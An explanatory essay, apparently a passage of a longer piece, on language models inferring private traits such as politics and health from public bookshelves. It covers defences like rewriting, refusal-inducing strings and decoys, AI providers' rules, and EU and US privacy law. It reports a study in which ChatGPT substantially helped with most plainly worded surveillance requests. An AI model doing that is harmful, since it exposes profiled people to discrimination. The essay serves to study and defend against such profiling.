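The method depends on the guesses. Five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 without them protected people less than two rounds with them. But each round removes some of the text's meaning, and the rating for meaning fell from 0.79 after the first round to 0.67 after the third.

Rewriting hides specific facts better than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 named the right city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking, but it still named the right country in 46.1%. It could also guess from stereotypes. If someone discusses which shade of lipstick to wear, a model may guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct reference to her sex is removed, and the rewriter could prevent that guess only by changing the topic.

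A bare list of books leaves even less to rewrite. Quietharbor could make a review vaguer, but a title can't be made vaguer, so the only choices are to keep the book on the list or remove it.

Staab and colleagues do not promise protection against a stronger model or one with more background information. This matters because public text can stay online for years, and its author cannot rewrite copies that other people have made. Their method costs under 3.5 cents per comment per round with GPT-4, but using GPT-4 requires people to send the unprotected text to an AI company. Llama 3.1 70B, which users can run on their own hardware, did almost as well. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to guess, rewrite and check the result locally.

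### Making the model refuse

Yan and colleagues combine two defences. The first, TRACE, refines the guess-and-rewrite method. It identifies the words a model attends to most when guessing a trait, has a model explain the guess step by step, and gives both to the rewriter. The second, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and adds a short string at the end. A search program chooses the string so that a model asked about the author replies that it cannot answer.

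They tested the defences on SynthPAI (the dataset of invented Reddit users), other synthetic comments, and a small set of real Reddit comments. The table shows the percentage of traits each profiling model guessed correctly on SynthPAI when GPT-4o rewrote the comments.

| Profiling model | No defence | Staab and colleagues' method | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
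| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% | – |

The scores near zero overstate the protection, because a profiler who gets a refusal can still guess at random, which would raise accuracy to about 14%. The results on real comments were similar, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 79% to 30% after TRACE. Every percentage reported for that test is a multiple of one-seventieth, so the test probably covered only 70 traits.

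TRACE's protection still works when a different model does the profiling, because no model can use a clue that has been removed from the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the text, Gemini's profiling accuracy fell almost as much as GPT-4o's.

RPS is much more fragile. Finding a string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not run the search on GPT-4o or Gemini. A string they tuned on three Llama models also worked on two smaller ones that they had not used for tuning, but these were closely related to the first three. When the profiler expected an added string and took precautions, accuracy on one set of synthetic comments rose from 0% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2% to 27% for Llama 2 7B. That is about half of what the models achieved on undefended text, so the string still reduced accuracy but was far from preventing the guess.

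TRACE can also remove the point of a comment. In one example, a man from Montreal remembers his teenage passion for James Bond, Sean Connery and the original novels. The rewritten version is about "those famous movies and the classics", and the model's guess changes from male to female. A language model gave TRACE's rewrites average scores of 81 to 87 out of 100, but someone looking for a film to watch could not tell from this one which films the man liked.

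### How many decoys a shelf needs

Quietharbor could instead keep the revealing books and add misleading ones. In the earlier example, five independent books with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each made the odds that quietharbor is a liberal 7.6 to 1. An equally strong decoy divides the odds by 1.5, so cancelling five revealing books takes five decoys:

1.5⁵ × (1/1.5)⁵ = 1

Books picked at random do much less to block the inference, because some are more common in one group and some in the other. The last two rows below are based on the assumption that each random book is 1.1 times as common in one group as in the other.

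| Books added | Odds of being a liberal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Two strong decoys | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Five strong decoys | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ten strong decoys | 1 to 7.6 | 12% |
| Twenty random books, ten pointing each way | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Twenty random books, twelve pointing away from liberal | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |

With ten decoys, quietharbor looks like a conservative. Anyone who suspects the trick can reverse the guess, as happened with BlurMe's invented film ratings.

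Choosing the right number of decoys is difficult because books can provide overlapping evidence. If quietharbor's five revealing books all came from one magazine's recommendations, the true odds are only 1.5 to 1. One independent decoy would then lower the probability to 50%, but five would lower it to 16%. Quietharbor would need to know how common each book is in each group and which books the same people tend to own. A language model could suggest decoys, but its estimates may be wrong, and a profiler's model may weight the same books differently.

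Adding one openly conservative bestseller might offset what all five books suggest about the reader's politics. But friends would see it too, and an employer who dislikes conservatives could act on it. Decoys that hide someone's politics may also suggest a false religion or income, so they get harder to choose with each extra trait the person wants to hide. The decoy playlists tested on Spotify users had a similar drawback, because the service needed to know a user's true trait before it could hide it.

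Removing the five books is simpler. If 94% of liberals and 96% of other people don't own a particular book, its absence is almost no evidence about whether someone is liberal (a likelihood ratio of 0.98). But someone who removes every revealing title loses much of the reason for keeping a public shelf.

### What a website can change

A website can protect users who take no precautions themselves by making reading lists private by default. Strangers then have no list to give a model, however good the model is. The website can still infer traits from the lists, and its public recommendations may still reveal some purchases, as Calandrino and colleagues showed. Private lists also make it harder for readers to discover books through strangers with similar tastes.

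For shelves that stay public, Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast programs can request user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk downloads. If a website let each visitor open one shelf every ten seconds, one visitor would need almost 12 days to collect 100,000 shelves. But someone curious about quietharbor needs to open only that user's shelf. Such limits restore some practical obscurity for most users, but not for a person whom somebody has already singled out. They also don't protect data that others have already copied, such as the archived Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used, and they make it harder for researchers to measure the problem.

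A website could also publish less detail. Hiding the date of each rating would make re-identification harder, since dates helped Narayanan and Shmatikov identify people from very few ratings, but it would do less to prevent attribute inference. Hiding star ratings wouldn't help much with that, since in the BlurMe data the choice of films revealed gender almost as well without them. To hide much more, the website would have to replace titles with broad categories, such as "popular science, 12 books".

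Formal privacy methods don't solve this problem either, because their designers had other aims. Under k-anonymity, every record in a published table must look the same as at least k − 1 others. If quietharbor's record matches nine others and all ten people are liberals, the table reveals quietharbor's politics without revealing which record is whose.

Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise so that published results hardly depend on whether any one person's data is included. It is designed to let people learn general patterns. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that if everything learned from a data release counted as a privacy violation, so would learning that smoking causes cancer. Experts who defended the method in a dispute over the 2020 US census made the same distinction in the title of their response,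 *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

The distinction makes sense for someone deciding whether to take part in a survey, since the survey will find the link between smoking and cancer with or without them. It doesn't help quietharbor, because a differentially private study could still show that liberals are more likely to own the book on black holes, and anyone could then apply that finding to quietharbor's public shelf.

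### Lists of numbers in place of titles

Companies that run recommenders often share data with outside firms as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. People often assume that embeddings protect privacy because nobody can read them. Beková and Alves (2026) tested this assumption in *Encoded but Exposed*, using popular films from MovieLens and popular books from Goodreads.

In their test, an outsider has embeddings of a company's film or book descriptions and knows which model produced them. The outsider embeds other text about known titles with the same model and ranks the titles by how closely they match. The score is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table gives the range of scores across six embedding models, with 1,000 candidate titles.

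| Text behind the company's numbers | Text the outsider has | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Title | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73–0.95 |
| Description | A different description | 0.70–0.82 | 0.44–0.71 |
| Vague description | Title | 0.12–0.17 | 0.28–0.41 |
| Vague description | A different description | 0.43–0.51 | 0.43–0.51 |

The embeddings often revealed a book's title even when the two descriptions came from different sources. Descriptions without names or other obvious identifiers were safer, particularly against an outsider who had only titles. They helped much less against an outsider who had descriptions, and for one of the six models they made books slightly easier to identify.

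The vaguer film descriptions also made the recommender worse at predicting ratings and at ranking films in the order a person would prefer. This is hard to avoid, because details that identify a film also help to predict who will like it.

Beková and Alves then tried to find individual MovieLens users from a few of their ratings, and usually succeeded. Vague descriptions gave users substantial protection only when an outsider had nothing but titles. Beková and Alves did not try to infer anyone's politics or religion, but an outsider who recovers the titles behind the numbers can give them to a language model like any other list.

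### What model makers forbid

The companies that run the best-known models have different rules about profiling. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are the most direct. They forbid classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, expressly including "inferring sensitive attributes". On a plain reading, a visitor may not ask ChatGPT how quietharbor votes, even out of curiosity.

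Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no general ban on inferring traits from text. It forbids using biometric data, such as faces, to infer politics or religion. It also forbids tracking people's online activities without consent and unmasking pseudonymous users to harass or harm them. Its guidance for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is stricter and forbids building profiles around people's protected or sensitive characteristics. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent, but doesn't mention inferring traits.

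*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. It found that the terms differed greatly in strictness and detail, and that they complicated work for researchers in fields such as psychology and computational social science. A broad ban can also cover studies that measure the danger. Read literally, OpenAI's current rule would require special permission to repeat Lee and colleagues' test of political inference on GPT-4o.

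A written rule also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Hussain and Vincent (2026) report in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests in the spring of 2026. This is good evidence that refusals were unreliable. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT would guess a stranger's religion, because most kinds of request in the test went well beyond guessing traits, and the requests weren't chosen to estimate how often ChatGPT complies.

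Profiling is hard for models to recognise partly because it resembles ordinary work. Lermen and colleagues point out that much of their re-identification method consists of harmless-looking tasks such as summarising text. A model that refused every question about what sort of person reads a book would be of little use to publishers and librarians.

Companies can also monitor accounts and ban people who misuse their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes banning users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One had asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another had asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

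### Models outside the makers' control

Monitoring and bans don't work for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, because the maker never sees the questions and has no account to suspend. Even small, old open models can make useful guesses. On one set of synthetic comments with no defence applied, six of the seven open models that Yan and colleagues tested guessed 50% to 58% of traits correctly, compared with 68% to 71% for the closed models. The smallest open model got 33%. The researchers needed only one or two gaming graphics cards to run the open models, and newer ones are much more capable. Refusals by ChatGPT or Claude may therefore stop a curious neighbour, but probably not a data broker with technical staff.

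Makers of open-weight models can still set conditions in their licences. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. Meta can act on a breach only if it discovers one. Whether a guess about quietharbor breaks the rule depends on what the law allows people to infer from a public bookshelf.

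## The view that existing law already covers inferred traits

Some people argue that European law already restricts guesses about quietharbor, whatever a model's licence allows. A record that quietharbor is "probably a liberal" is information about quietharbor, so anyone who creates it has legal duties, just as if they had recorded quietharbor's address. Stricter rules apply if the guess concerns politics, religion or health. Supporters of this view rely mainly on judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court has treated a partner's name and an order for non-prescription medicine as data that reveal sensitive traits, but it has never ruled on a film rating or a bookshelf.

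### When an opinion about someone is personal data

Suppose quietharbor has moved from the United States to Ireland. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It isn't obvious that this definition includes conclusions other people draw about that person.

In *YS* (2014), which the court decided under an earlier law, three people seeking residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal notes on their applications. The court held that facts about them in the notes, such as nationality and religion, were personal data, but the officials' legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the analysis described how officials had applied the law, and that applicants could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

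In *Nowak* (2017), by contrast, the court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had asked for his script after failing an exam. The court explained that opinions and assessments count as personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

A model's guess about how quietharbor votes is much more like the examiner's comments than the Dutch legal analysis. Its content is about quietharbor, its purpose is usually to decide how to treat quietharbor, and its effect could be that quietharbor loses a job.

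*Nowak* is less useful to someone who wants a wrong guess corrected. The court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if, for example, they did not record what the examiner had concluded. By analogy, a company could argue that "70% likely to be a liberal" is an accurate record of a model's output, even if quietharbor votes for conservatives.

The person must also be identifiable, which is less certain when they use a pseudonym. Under the GDPR, this depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. But Lermen and colleagues found that language models have made many pseudonymous accounts cheap to identify, so more of these accounts may now fall within the law.

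### Rulings on traits that someone has to deduce

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. These are the main kinds of special category data. Age, income and marital status are not on the list, so guesses about them get only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

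*OT* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The CJEU held that publishing such data counts as processing special category data, because the stricter rules for that category would otherwise lose much of their effect.

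The same reasoning would cover a film rating that revealed someone's politics. But a partner's name is far stronger evidence of sexual orientation than a five-star rating of *Fahrenheit 9/11* is of how someone votes, and the court did not discuss how strong the evidence must be. The court was also asked about political opinions and trade union membership, but it mentioned only sexual orientation in its formal answer. The law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *What is in a name?* that the court could have chosen a narrower interpretation, under which a name does not "concern" sexual orientation even if it reveals it.

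*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) is about observed behaviour. Meta had collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps, and linked the visits to their Facebook accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered it to stop doing so without consent, and Meta sued. The German court's questions to the CJEU mentioned gay dating sites and political parties' websites. The CJEU held that collecting and linking such visits is processing of special category data if the visits reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else. It left the German court to decide whether they did.

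The law firm Fieldfisher explains in *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* that the data can be sensitive whatever the company's purpose and whether or not the information is accurate. A false guess about quietharbor's religion would therefore get the same protection as a correct one. If a company flagged people for a rare trait, it would not help the company to cite the sceptics' finding that most people flagged this way don't have the trait.

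The judgment applies more easily to some ratings than to others. The court was discussing websites that relate to a sensitive category, such as a political party's website. A devotional film relates to religion in much the same way. A field study of wolves doesn't relate to any of the sensitive categories, even if liberals are more likely to own it.

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) is the case most similar to one about reading lists, because it concerns what people buy. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, including some that need no prescription. A competitor sued him for processing customers' health data without their explicit consent. The CJEU held that a customer's name, delivery address and order are health data because they link a person to a medicine and its uses (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, press release, 2024). This applies even if the medicine may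 be for somebody else, or if the link to the customer holds only with "a certain degree of probability".

This reasoning applies fairly well to quietharbor's two guides for parents of diabetic children. They link quietharbor to a medical condition, and it wouldn't matter if quietharbor were a librarian who bought them for work. The reasoning applies much less well to a high rating for a film about a cancer patient, since most people who enjoy such films have no particular connection to cancer.

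In *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, one item was enough to infer the private trait, and anybody could follow the deduction. Quietharbor's politics would have to be inferred from many weak clues. The best evidence that the law also covers statistical guesses is a case against the Austrian postal service, which used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for that party's advertising. According to *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the postal service eventually had to pay a €16 million penalty.

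### What quietharbor has "manifestly made public"

A data broker would probably answer that quietharbor chose to publish the shelf. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and anyone can open the page.

The court interpreted this exception narrowly in the Meta case. Visiting a website does not count as making the visit public, and clicking a Like button counts only if the user explicitly chose beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see the result. The exception may apply to quietharbor's list of titles if quietharbor deliberately made the shelf public, but it may not if the website made shelves public by default and quietharbor never changed the setting.

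In *Schrems* (C-446/21), decided in 2024, the CJEU considered whether a person's public disclosure of a trait allows a company to process other data about it. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, mentioned at a public panel discussion in Vienna that he was gay. He had not put this on his Facebook profile, but had received advertisements aimed at gay people. The court accepted that he might have made his orientation public on the panel and left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had. It held that, even if he had, his statement did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising. The court also ruled that Meta must limit which types of data it uses for advertising and for how long.

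The broker could argue that if the titles are sensitive because they reveal politics, then quietharbor published sensitive data by publishing the titles. On this argument, the broad reading of "revealing" that brings the shelf under Article 9 also lets the broker use the exception.

Quietharbor could answer that the shelf made public an interest in wolves, and that the label "liberal" is new information quietharbor never published. Schrems had publicly stated his sexual orientation and still kept protection for other data about it, so it would be odd if someone who had stated nothing had less protection. Quietharbor has the better argument, but the data in *Schrems* came from tracking people across websites, not from a page that anyone could read. The broker's reading therefore remains possible until a court rules on data from a public page.

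Even if the exception applied, the rest of the GDPR would still bind the broker. The broker would need a legal basis for the guess, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on quietharbor, and quietharbor could object.

### The attempt to protect only direct disclosures

All these rulings depend on how the court reads the word "revealing", which legislators can change. A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, leaked in November 2025, and noyb published its text beside the current law.

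| Version | Data whose processing Article 9 restricts |
|---|---|
| Current law | Data "revealing" politics, religion and similar traits |
| Leaked draft, November 2025 | Data that "directly reveals" them "in relation to a specific data subject" |
| Commission's published proposal, 19 November 2025 | As in current law, with new exceptions for AI and identity checks |
| Council's position, 21 October 2026 | As in current law, with stricter conditions on those exceptions |

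The draft's explanatory text stated that there is usually no significant risk when someone can infer a trait only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". noyb pointed out that this closely follows the wording of *OT* but reverses the result. The draft also excluded information that did not concern a particular person "with certainty", which would have excluded almost every guess a language model makes.

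Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* concluded that only explicit statements, such as "I am Muslim", would have kept the stricter protection. noyb objected that this would protect someone who announced having cancer better than someone who kept it secret but whose illness a company deduced. The draft's justification was that the GDPR's general rules would still apply to such deductions and were sufficient.

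The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved". The episode supports the view that existing law covers inference, since the drafters evidently thought they had to rewrite Article 9 to exclude it. It also shows that a small change in wording could remove most of that protection.

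The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also let sensitive data remain in AI training material under certain conditions. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that such data may be present only incidentally, and that a company that finds it must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Someone who asks a model to guess a stranger's religion is not processing religious data incidentally, so this exception should not help them.

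Opinions on such an exception differ. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected to an earlier version in its *Assessment of the first draft* because sensitive data could stay inside AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, had recommended an exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in training.

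Two other parts of the Council's text could matter more to quietharbor. A new article would let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they process ordinary personal data to develop or run AI. noyb thinks this would automatically permit almost anything done with AI, while Cornelißen says companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. If noyb is right, guessing quietharbor's income or marital status with a language model would become much easier to justify. Under another article, pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A broker that knew only the name "quietharbor" might try to rely on that.

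None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

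### California's treatment of inferences

Many American privacy laws protect particular kinds of records, such as video rental records, but the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly covers inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes and other traits.

In Opinion 20-303 (2022), California's attorney general concluded that when people ask a business what it knows about them, it must disclose any inference it has generated internally if the inference comes from a type of information listed in the law and the business uses it to build a profile of the person. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel need not disclose the postcode, because it isn't using it to build a profile.

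The law excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so a business need not disclose a fact it copied from a public register. Under the opinion, however, an inference from that fact is new information, which the business must disclose, though it may keep its algorithm secret.

This reasoning seems to fit quietharbor's shelf exactly, but the attorney general's office wrote its opinion when "publicly available" meant government records. Since 2023, the term has also covered information that people lawfully make available to the general public themselves, such as a public bookshelf. The logic is the same for both kinds of source, but the office did not have to consider the newer kind, and its opinion does not bind the courts.

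California law mostly gives people rights over a guess after a business has made it, whereas Article 9 can forbid making the guess. Californians can ask a business to show them a guess or correct it, and they can stop its sale. The ordinary right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so a business could argue that the right doesn't cover its own guesses. California's list of sensitive information includes religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation but not political opinions, so quietharbor would have only the basic rights over a guess about their vote.

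### One bookshelf and three readers

A data broker in Ireland might download quietharbor's shelf, have a language model label its owner "liberal" and "parent of a diabetic child", and sell both labels. The labels would be personal data under *Nowak* and concern traits listed in Article 9. Because quietharbor has not consented, the broker would have to rely on the uncertain argument that quietharbor made the information public. The broker would also have to tell quietharbor about the profile, normally within a month, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

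If the broker sold a score and a lender relied heavily on it to refuse quietharbor a loan, the broker would also be subject to the GDPR's rule allowing automated decisions only in limited circumstances. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision, even if the lender makes the final refusal.

In California, the same broker could lawfully make both guesses. It would have to disclose them on request if it met one of the law's thresholds, such as buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 people or households. A separate law, the Delete Act, requires data brokers to process deletion requests made through a single state website.

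An employer who asks a chatbot to infer quietharbor's politics from their books is in a weak position under the GDPR. Regulators rarely accept that job applicants consent freely, since applicants might lose the job by refusing. The exceptions for employment cover duties and rights under employment law, such as handling sick pay, and don't extend to curiosity about how a candidate votes. Larger Californian employers would have to disclose any profile they built if the applicant asked for it, but an employer who reads the chatbot's answer without keeping a record may have nothing to disclose.

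A private person who infers a trait out of curiosity, for example by asking a chatbot how a neighbour votes and telling nobody, probably breaks neither law, although the broker is not allowed to make the same inference. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, and California's act covers businesses. The company that provides the chatbot still has duties under the GDPR, because the household exemption covers only the private user.

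The exemption is narrower than many people expect. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had posted details about her colleagues on a web page, including one person's foot injury. The CJEU held that publishing them to an unlimited audience was not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), it ruled that a man whose home security camera also filmed the street could not rely on the exemption. If the neighbour posted "quietharbor is a liberal with a diabetic child" on a public forum, the GDPR would apply to the post. A private message to one friend would probably stay exempt, although it could do as much damage if the friend were quietharbor's boss.

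### Finding out about a guess and punishing it

These rights are of little use to people who don't know that anyone has profiled them. Quietharbor can ask a company for a copy of its data but must first know which company to ask. People are also unlikely to find out about a broker that ignores its duty to notify them.

The Digital Omnibus could make this harder. According to Cornelißen, the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

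Detection matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose that a broker makes a profit of €600,000 by profiling 100,000 people, and that a regulator would fine it as much as the Austrian postal service. The expected fine exceeds the profit once the chance of getting caught is above:

€600,000 / €16,000,000 = 3.75%

A regulator that caught one such broker in twenty would make the business unprofitable on average. But a small broker would probably get a much smaller fine, so the regulator would have to catch a larger share of them.

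Cases also take years. The dating app Grindr argued that using the app did not reveal anyone's sexual orientation, because straight people could download it too. Norwegian courts rejected this argument after five years of litigation, according to noyb. Enforcing the law against a foreign company can be even harder. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it.

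Individuals can sue for compensation, but the harm from a guess may be hard to prove. One man sued the Austrian postal service because he was offended that it had linked him to a particular political party. In 2023, the CJEU ruled that he had to show he had suffered damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

### If every rating is sensitive

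The opposite objection is that the court's reasoning covers too much. In the earlier example, owning the book on black holes raised the probability that quietharbor was a liberal from 50% to 60%. If "a certain degree of probability" is enough for political opinions as well as health, the book's title might count as political data. The same would be true of most books and films, since few are equally popular with every group. Verfassungsblog (2025), a German constitutional law site, made this point about Article 9 while criticising the leaked draft, noting that AI can make any data relevant to a sensitive trait.

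The Meta judgment makes the problem worse because it applies Article 9 to a whole collection of data if even one item is sensitive, when the company collected the sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. One prayer book could bring all sixty of quietharbor's titles under Article 9. The exception for public data might protect a website that displays public shelves, but not one that stores private shelves or recommends books from them. A site that does either would need another exception, most likely explicit consent. If users had to consent every time they listed a novel, they would soon stop reading the requests.

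Critics made similar complaints about *Lindenapotheke*. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch called the court's appeal to a "high level of protection" the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law. If an order for an ordinary painkiller is health data, an order for a book about back pain seems to be health data too.

Courts could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence before they accept that data "reveal" a trait. The Meta judgment allows that, since national courts must decide whether the particular data do so. But if each item had to meet the standard on its own, the law would not cover a profiler who combined thirty weak clues.

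They could instead treat the titles as ordinary data and the label as sensitive. Goodreads could store the title of a book on wolves without special consent, while a broker that used the title to label someone a liberal would have to satisfy Article 9. This would fit quietharbor's case well, but it would not cover systems that never record the label. As noyb points out, advertising software can work from correlations alone, without a list of pregnant or gay people. A recommender could group quietharbor with liberal readers and show them all the same political advertisement without recording anybody's politics.

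## The view that laws built on disclosure cannot reach inference

Advertising software that never records anybody's politics is a difficult case even for European law. Some scholars think such cases show a deeper problem, because most privacy law controls who may pass information to whom, while an inference can start from information that nobody passed on improperly. For example, American legislators wrote laws on film and book records for lists much like quietharbor's. Those laws restrict the company or library that holds a list, so they offer no protection once readers post their lists themselves.

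### A judge's video rentals

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Bork's family had rented. The Washington City Paper published a profile of Bork based on the titles. Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, calls the profile a snarky attempt to see inside the judge's psyche. The profile revealed little more than a fondness for James Bond and Alfred Hitchcock.

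The scandal that led to the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 involved both a leak and an attempt to infer something from it, and Congress knew that people draw conclusions from titles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), describes a custody dispute in which a woman's lawyer asked for a record of every film her husband had rented, hoping to use his viewing habits to show that he was an unfit father. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that intelligence agencies might examine people's reading lists, and warned that "a watched society is a conformist society".

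But the Act restricts only disclosure. Its current text, the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, bars companies that rent, sell or deliver videos from knowingly disclosing information that identifies a customer as having requested or obtained specific ones. The exceptions include disclosure with the customer's written consent and disclosure to police who have a warrant. A customer can sue a company that breaks this rule for at least $2,500. In the Senate debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Personal Privacy with Respect to Videotapes, Audiovisual Materials, and Library Materials* (1988), Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley said, respectively, that the law would protect information from "unlawful disclosure" and that it acted "in a narrow area".

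The table shows how narrow that area is.

| What happens | Does the Act forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A video service sells customers' names with the titles they watched | Yes, unless they consented |
| It sells names and addresses with the subject matter of the films, only for marketing to those customers | No, if they had a clear chance to opt out |
| It infers customers' politics and uses the results itself | No |
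| It sells the label "liberal" without any titles | Probably not |
| A stranger infers politics from ratings that customers posted | No |

Under the marketing exception, a service could tell a publisher which customers watch religious films, as long as the publisher uses the list only to sell things to those customers. The label "liberal" probably falls outside the Act because it doesn't identify a specific video. A court could read the Act's definition of protected information more broadly because it begins with "includes", but the text never mentions conclusions that someone draws from a customer's viewing.

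If Bork had kept a public diary on Letterboxd, a website where people log and rate films, the newspaper could have written the same profile without anyone breaking the Act. If a clerk leaked the list today, the store would be liable under the Act for the leak, but the reporter would not be liable for drawing conclusions from it.

One part of the Act does limit inference indirectly, by requiring companies to destroy identifiable records within a year of no longer needing them.

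### Libraries and bookshops

The original bill also covered library records. The committee wrote that it could not resolve how the library provision should apply to law enforcement. According to College & Research Libraries News, the committee removed the provision because members expected an amendment on national security letters, which let investigators demand records without a judge's approval.

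State laws protect most library users instead. The American Library Association's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records* counts 48 states and the District of Columbia with laws that keep library records confidential. Kentucky and Hawaii have official legal opinions to the same effect. Hawaii's opinion, from 1990, rests on a concern about inference, that borrowing records reveal people's "thoughts, associations, or beliefs". But the usual protection is a ban on releasing the records. Arkansas also requires public libraries to use a lending system that stops linking borrowers to items once they return them, according to the version of its law that the Association reproduces.

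Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026), in *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the laws of all fifty states and urged legislators to update them. They also urged companies that work with libraries to protect borrowers' data better. Both changes would help people whose borrowing records are private, but not people who list the same books in public.

California's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011) extended similar protection to bookshops and e-book services. Police who want a reader's records need a court order, and the court must find probable cause, a compelling interest, and that no less intrusive method would work. According to infoDOCKET's *California Adds Digital Books to Privacy Laws* (2011), the bill's sponsor, Leland Yee, said that people should be free to buy books without fear of "witch hunts".

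However, the law mainly bars a book service from knowingly giving a reader's information to state or local agencies and limits when anyone can go to court to make the service hand it over. It does not stop the service from selling the information to a private company. Goodreads may not even count as a book service, since the law covers businesses whose primary purpose is the "rental, purchase, borrowing, browsing, or viewing" of books. Whether it counts hardly matters for quietharbor's public shelf, because a police officer can open the page without asking Goodreads for anything.

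### The lawsuit against Netflix

Disclosure law is more useful when a company releases private records. In December 2009, four subscribers sued Netflix over the ratings file that Narayanan and Shmatikov had attacked. Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Allege Netflix Failed to Protect ‘Anonymized’ Data, Violated Privacy Policies* (2010) reported that they wanted to represent about 500,000 people. The lead plaintiff, who sued as Jane Doe, was a lesbian mother from Ohio who had not come out publicly. According to Courthouse News, the complaint described the ratings as "a permanent public record on the Internet" that anyone with the file could exploit.

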